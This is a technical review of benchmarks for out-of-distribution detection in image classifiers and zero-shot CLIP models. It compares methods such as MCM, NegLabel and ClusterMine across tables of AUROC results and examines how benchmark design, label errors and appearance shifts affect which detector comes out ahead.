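The maximum logit had a slightly higher AUROC than the softmax on ImageNet-OOD, 80.5% against 79.8%. But when Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky counted misclassified ImageNet photographs as images to reject, the softmax did better, with 86.9% against 84.1%.

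They explained the reversal by dividing the known images into those the classifier named correctly and those it misnamed. For correctly named images, the softmax and the maximum logit separated known from unknown about equally well, with AUROCs of 86.9% and 86.3%. For misnamed images, the softmax had an AUROC of 54.7% and the maximum logit 61.8%. The maximum logit's overall advantage therefore came from giving higher scores to misnamed known images.

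They call this the opposite of what a system for catching failures should do. The same change is an improvement for a user who wants every image of a listed class accepted, whatever name the program gives it. Two studies can therefore test the same detectors on the same images and recommend different ones, because they differ on which images the system should accept.

### Splitting sibling classes

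These results come from classifiers that had learned their classes from ImageNet photographs. Zero-shot CLIP has no such training, so it might react less to a drawing or a blurred picture. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (Noda, Miyai and colleagues, 2025) tested nine CLIP-based methods with three new sets of images.

ImageNet-X changes only the class. Noda and colleagues grouped the 1,000 ImageNet classes under 558 parent classes and put half of each group on the list. They then balanced the halves to get 500 listed and 500 unlisted classes, with 25,000 images in each half. For example, "dalmatian" is listed and "Great Pyrenees" is not. All the images come from ImageNet, so a model can't use differences in how they were collected to tell which are unknown.

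The split is less strict than the example suggests. With 1,000 classes in 558 groups, at least 116 groups must contain a single class, which has no sibling to put on the other side of the split. Near-duplicate classes, such as "laptop" and "notebook", could also end up on opposite sides.

The table gives AUROC. "Common" combines iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O, and "hard" combines SSB-hard and NINCO. Both use all 1,000 ImageNet names as the list. ImageNet-FS-X adds shifted images to ImageNet-X. The first five methods are zero-shot. The others learn from labelled images of the listed classes, with one image per class for IDPrompt and 16 for the rest. CoOp and LoCoOp learn the words that surround each class name.

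| Method | Common | Hard | ImageNet-X | ImageNet-FS-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 90.5% | 63.7% | 74.3% | 68.8% |
| GL-MCM | 92.1% | 67.4% | 75.4% | 70.8% |
| NegLabel | 94.8% | 70.4% | 72.2% | 68.5% |
| EOE | 93.1% | 67.9% | 77.1% | 71.8% |
| CLIPN | 93.8% | 82.5% | 77.1% | 69.8% |
| CoOp | 92.4% | 67.5% | 76.6% | 69.4% |
| LoCoOp | 93.5% | 67.8% | 73.7% | 68.4% |
| NegPrompt | 92.7% | 76.9% | 81.0% | 75.1% |
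| IDPrompt | 90.4% | 60.4% | 67.4% | 62.3% |

Every method did much worse on ImageNet-X than on the common test, even though its list of class names is half as long. Its unknown classes are closer to the listed ones, and the difference in appearance between image collections is gone. The comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed.

NegLabel had the highest AUROC on the common test but the second lowest on ImageNet-X, which is consistent with its selection of words far from those on the list. EOE, which takes its negative names from a language model, did better than NegLabel on ImageNet-X.

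MCM and most of the other methods scored lower on the hard test than on ImageNet-X, but part of that difference comes from faulty labels. Almost nine tenths of the hard images come from SSB-hard, and Bitterwolf and colleagues found an ImageNet class in 41.6% of the SSB-hard images they checked. If those images scored like images of known classes, even a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only about 81% on the hard test. CLIPN's 82.5% is slightly above that estimate, so its score may depend on something besides whether a listed class is present.

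### Shifting the unknown images too

For ImageNet-FS-X, Noda and colleagues added images from ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C and divided them by the same lists of classes. Half of the images on each side now look different from ordinary ImageNet photographs. (The paper gives 495 listed and 492 unlisted classes for ImageNet-R, which has only 200 classes in total, so those counts can't be right.)

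OpenOOD's full-spectrum test included shifted images only on the known side. A detector that ignores class and gives a low score to anything that doesn't look like an ImageNet photograph would therefore give low scores to shifted images that don't look like one, even though their classes are known.

| Known images | Unknown images | AUROC of a detector that reacts only to appearance |
|---|---|---|
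| ImageNet photographs | pictures in another style | up to 100% |
| ImageNet photographs | similar photographs | about 50% |
| Drawings | photographs similar to ImageNet's | close to 0% |
| Photographs and shifted images | photographs similar to ImageNet's | below 50% |
| Photographs and shifted images | the same mixture | about 50% |

ImageNet-FS-X has the design in the last row. Reacting to appearance doesn't help a detector there, and it can't push the AUROC below chance as in the rows above. But it still hides differences in class. Write $A_{us}$ for the AUROC when the known image looks usual and the unknown one is shifted, and similarly for the other combinations. Since about half of the images on each side are shifted,

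$$\text{AUROC} \approx \tfrac{1}{4}\left(A_{uu} + A_{ss} + A_{us} + A_{su}\right)$$

For MCM, $A_{uu}$ is the ImageNet-X result, 74.3%. Suppose MCM separates classes equally well among shifted images but gives every shifted image a lower score than every usual one. Then $A_{ss}$ is also 74.3%, $A_{us}$ is 100% and $A_{su}$ is 0%, so the overall AUROC is 62.2%. The actual figure, 68.8%, lies between 62.2% and 74.3%, so MCM's drop could come entirely from its sensitivity to appearance, entirely from classes being harder to tell apart in drawings and corrupted pictures, or from both. Separate results for the four combinations would show which, but Noda and colleagues report only the combined figure.

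The drop was consistent across methods, ranging from 3.7 percentage points for NegLabel to 7.3 for CLIPN. The methods also ranked similarly in the two tests, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

They also conclude that methods trained on a few labelled images lose more performance than zero-shot ones, because training fits them to the appearance of those images. Their figures support this only weakly. The average drop was 5.9 points for the four trained methods and 5.3 for the zero-shot ones, and CLIPN, a zero-shot method, had the largest drop.

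### Wildlife cameras and satellite pictures

Drawings and artificial corruptions may not resemble the changes that users encounter, so Noda and colleagues built Wilds-FS-X from two collections in which appearance changes naturally. iWildCam contains pictures from wildlife cameras in different places, and FMoW contains satellite images of buildings and land use from different years. For each collection, they put a random half of the classes on the list of names.

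| Method | AUROC, iWildCam | AUROC, FMoW | Accuracy, iWildCam | Accuracy, FMoW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 76.4% | 52.8% | 7.6% | 20.1% |
| NegLabel | 78.7% | 53.7% | 7.6% | 20.1% |
| CoOp | 71.4% | 56.4% | 40.8% | 38.0% |
| LoCoOp | 65.5% | 56.0% | 45.4% | 38.6% |
| NegPrompt | 57.6% | 56.3% | 36.2% | 35.6% |

The accuracy columns cover only the unshifted images of listed classes, and the two zero-shot methods share CLIP's accuracy. On the satellite images, no method had an AUROC above 56.4%, so none could reliably reject unlisted types of building or land use.

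On iWildCam, CLIP named only 7.6% of the unshifted known images correctly, yet MCM separated known from unknown images better than it did on ImageNet-X. The "empty" class, which contains pictures with no animal, may explain this. Noda and colleagues listed 91 animal classes and treated the other 90 and the empty class as unknown. If half of the unknown images were empty, a score that ranked every animal image above every empty one would have an AUROC of 75%, even if it ranked known and unknown species at random.

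They don't report how many of the unknown images were empty. Rejecting empty scenes is correct when the list contains only animals, and it saves the owner of a wildlife camera a lot of work. But it is little evidence of whether the system would reject a raccoon when "raccoon" isn't on the list.

"Shifted" also means something different for zero-shot CLIP in this test. The shifted pictures come from cameras that weren't used to train the other methods, but zero-shot CLIP wasn't given example pictures from any of the cameras. Its accuracy was higher on the shifted set, at 14.7%, perhaps because that set contains a different mix of animals.

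Learning from labelled pictures raised accuracy considerably but lowered AUROC. CoOp, which uses the same rejection score as MCM, had an AUROC five percentage points lower. Noda and colleagues suggest that training interferes with detecting small differences between classes. But empty scenes and unlisted animals are pooled, so the trained methods may have become worse at rejecting either one.

A high AUROC is of limited use when most names are wrong. CLIP correctly named about 13% of the known animals across the shifted and unshifted sets combined.

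### Subjects that CLIP knows less well

CLIP does better on some satellite images than on others, so the particular classes matter as well as the type of image. *COOkeD* reports results on PatternNet, another collection of satellite images, which has 38 types of land or landmark. With half of the types on the list, the same kind of CLIP model that had trouble with textures correctly named 70% of the images of listed types. MCM's AUROC against the unlisted types was 71.9%, compared with 52.8% on FMoW.

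*COOkeD* also tested a collection of textures, with 23 of its 47 classes on the list. The next table gives AUROC for a CLIP model with a medium-sized image encoder. "Near" unknown images come from held-out classes in the same collection or, for ImageNet, from SSB-hard and NINCO. "Far" ones come from unrelated collections.

| Listed classes | MCM, near | NegLabel, near | MCM, far | NegLabel, far |
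|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 71.9% | 65.9% | 86.8% | 98.5% |
| Textures | 61.8% | 55.0% | 86.9% | 90.7% |
| 1,000 ImageNet classes | 68.9% | 73.2% | 91.3% | 94.7% |

Negative names helped with every set of far images in the table but made it harder to reject held-out satellite and texture classes. In these specialised subjects, NegLabel probably excluded the most useful words because they were too close to the names on the list.

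With a larger CLIP encoder, MCM's AUROC rose to 81.3% on the held-out satellite classes but reached only 65.9% on the held-out textures. Training an ordinary ResNet-18 classifier on labelled images of the listed satellite classes helped more, giving an AUROC of 94.9% against the held-out ones, compared with 72.5% for zero-shot CLIP with the softmax score.

### Zero-shot CLIP under changes in appearance

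*COOkeD* also repeated OpenOOD's full-spectrum design with zero-shot CLIP and two classifiers trained on ImageNet. The two trained classifiers were a ResNet-18 and a linear probe, which is a simple classifier that takes CLIP's image vectors as input. The COOkeD method averages the softmax probabilities of all three, so it needs labelled images as well as names. The AUROCs are for unknown images from NINCO.

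| Model | Accuracy, usual images | Accuracy, shifted images added | AUROC, usual images | AUROC, shifted images added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.2% | 48.8% | 77.7% | 63.9% |
| Linear probe | 74.6% | 61.9% | 76.9% | 60.4% |
| Zero-shot CLIP | 67.0% | 59.2% | 75.1% | 66.2% |
| COOkeD | 77.3% | 64.7% | 82.2% | 68.1% |

Zero-shot CLIP began with the lowest AUROC but lost the least, 8.9 percentage points, while the linear probe lost 16.5. Both models use the same image encoder, so the probe's extra loss must come from fitting a classifier to ImageNet photographs. This supports Noda and colleagues' explanation better than their own comparison does. A larger effect is expected because the probe learned from all of ImageNet's labelled images, not just 16 per class.

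Appearance still affected CLIP. If the mixture of known images was the same as in OpenOOD, CLIP's result implies an AUROC of about 58% for separating shifted known images from unknown images in NINCO. CLIP classified about 52% of the shifted images correctly.

Combining CLIP models helped without any training. An average of three CLIP models of different sizes reached 69.2% accuracy with the shifted images included and an AUROC of 74.8% over all the unknown collections. SCALE, a detector for conventional classifiers, had a higher AUROC of 76.8%, but its ResNet-50 classifier named only 54.4% of the known images correctly. A ranking by AUROC would put SCALE first even though the CLIP models named far more images correctly. *ΔEnergy* aims to improve both accuracy under covariate shift and the rejection of unlisted classes.

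### Taking the list from images

*ClusterMine* does not use the user's list. It groups unlabelled images of the known classes by the similarity of their CLIP vectors. For each image in a group, CLIP picks the best-matching word from a large dictionary, and the most frequent word becomes the group's name. Several groups can get the same name. The method treats these names as the known classes and all other dictionary words as negative names, then computes the same kind of score as NegLabel.

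Another test used ImageNet for the known images and a much larger CLIP model than the tests above. The average AUROC over six sets of unknown images was 94.6%, compared with 92.5% for MCM, which received the correct ImageNet names. FPR95 fell from 35.2% to 25.3%, and on NINCO from 49.0% to 30.3%.

Most of the improvement over MCM comes from using the dictionary rather than the grouping. A simpler version, PosMine, keeps every word that CLIP assigns to enough images, without forming groups. It had an average AUROC of 94.5% and an FPR95 of 26.4%. The dictionary was WordNet, so the method could choose from the exact names of many known and unknown classes.

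The paper reports that ClusterMine is also robust to most of the appearance changes tested, which include corruptions, sketches and other renditions. This is plausible, because the method uses ImageNet photographs only to choose words and doesn't fit a classifier to their appearance. But it doesn't ensure that the known classes match the user's list. If someone wants only dogs and the unlabelled pictures also include wolves, "wolf" can become a known class, so the user has to edit the mined names or choose the pictures carefully.

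### Why NegLabel does well in some tests and badly in others

*ClusterMine* reports that NegLabel was notably more robust to covariate shift than MCM in NegLabel's original experiments. Noda and colleagues also found that NegLabel lost less performance than MCM when they added shifted images. But NegLabel started lower on ImageNet-X, and the two methods finished almost level. A method can therefore lose little performance under covariate shift and still be poor at rejecting sibling classes.

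The choice of unknown images explains much of the remaining disagreement. In *ClusterMine*'s tests, NegLabel had an AUROC of 99.4% against iNaturalist's plants, and MCM had 96.6%. Against ImageNet-OOD, whose images resemble ImageNet's and show classes related to the listed ones, NegLabel had 82.7% and MCM had 89.7%. Whether a researcher who tested on only one of these sets would recommend negative names therefore depends on which set they used.

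The number of negative names also matters. NegLabel normally uses 10,000, and raising this to 40,000 increased its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD from 82.7% to 88.4%. On the plants, the same change lowered it from 99.4% to 98.6%. Someone who tunes the number on one kind of unknown image may therefore choose a setting that works less well on another.
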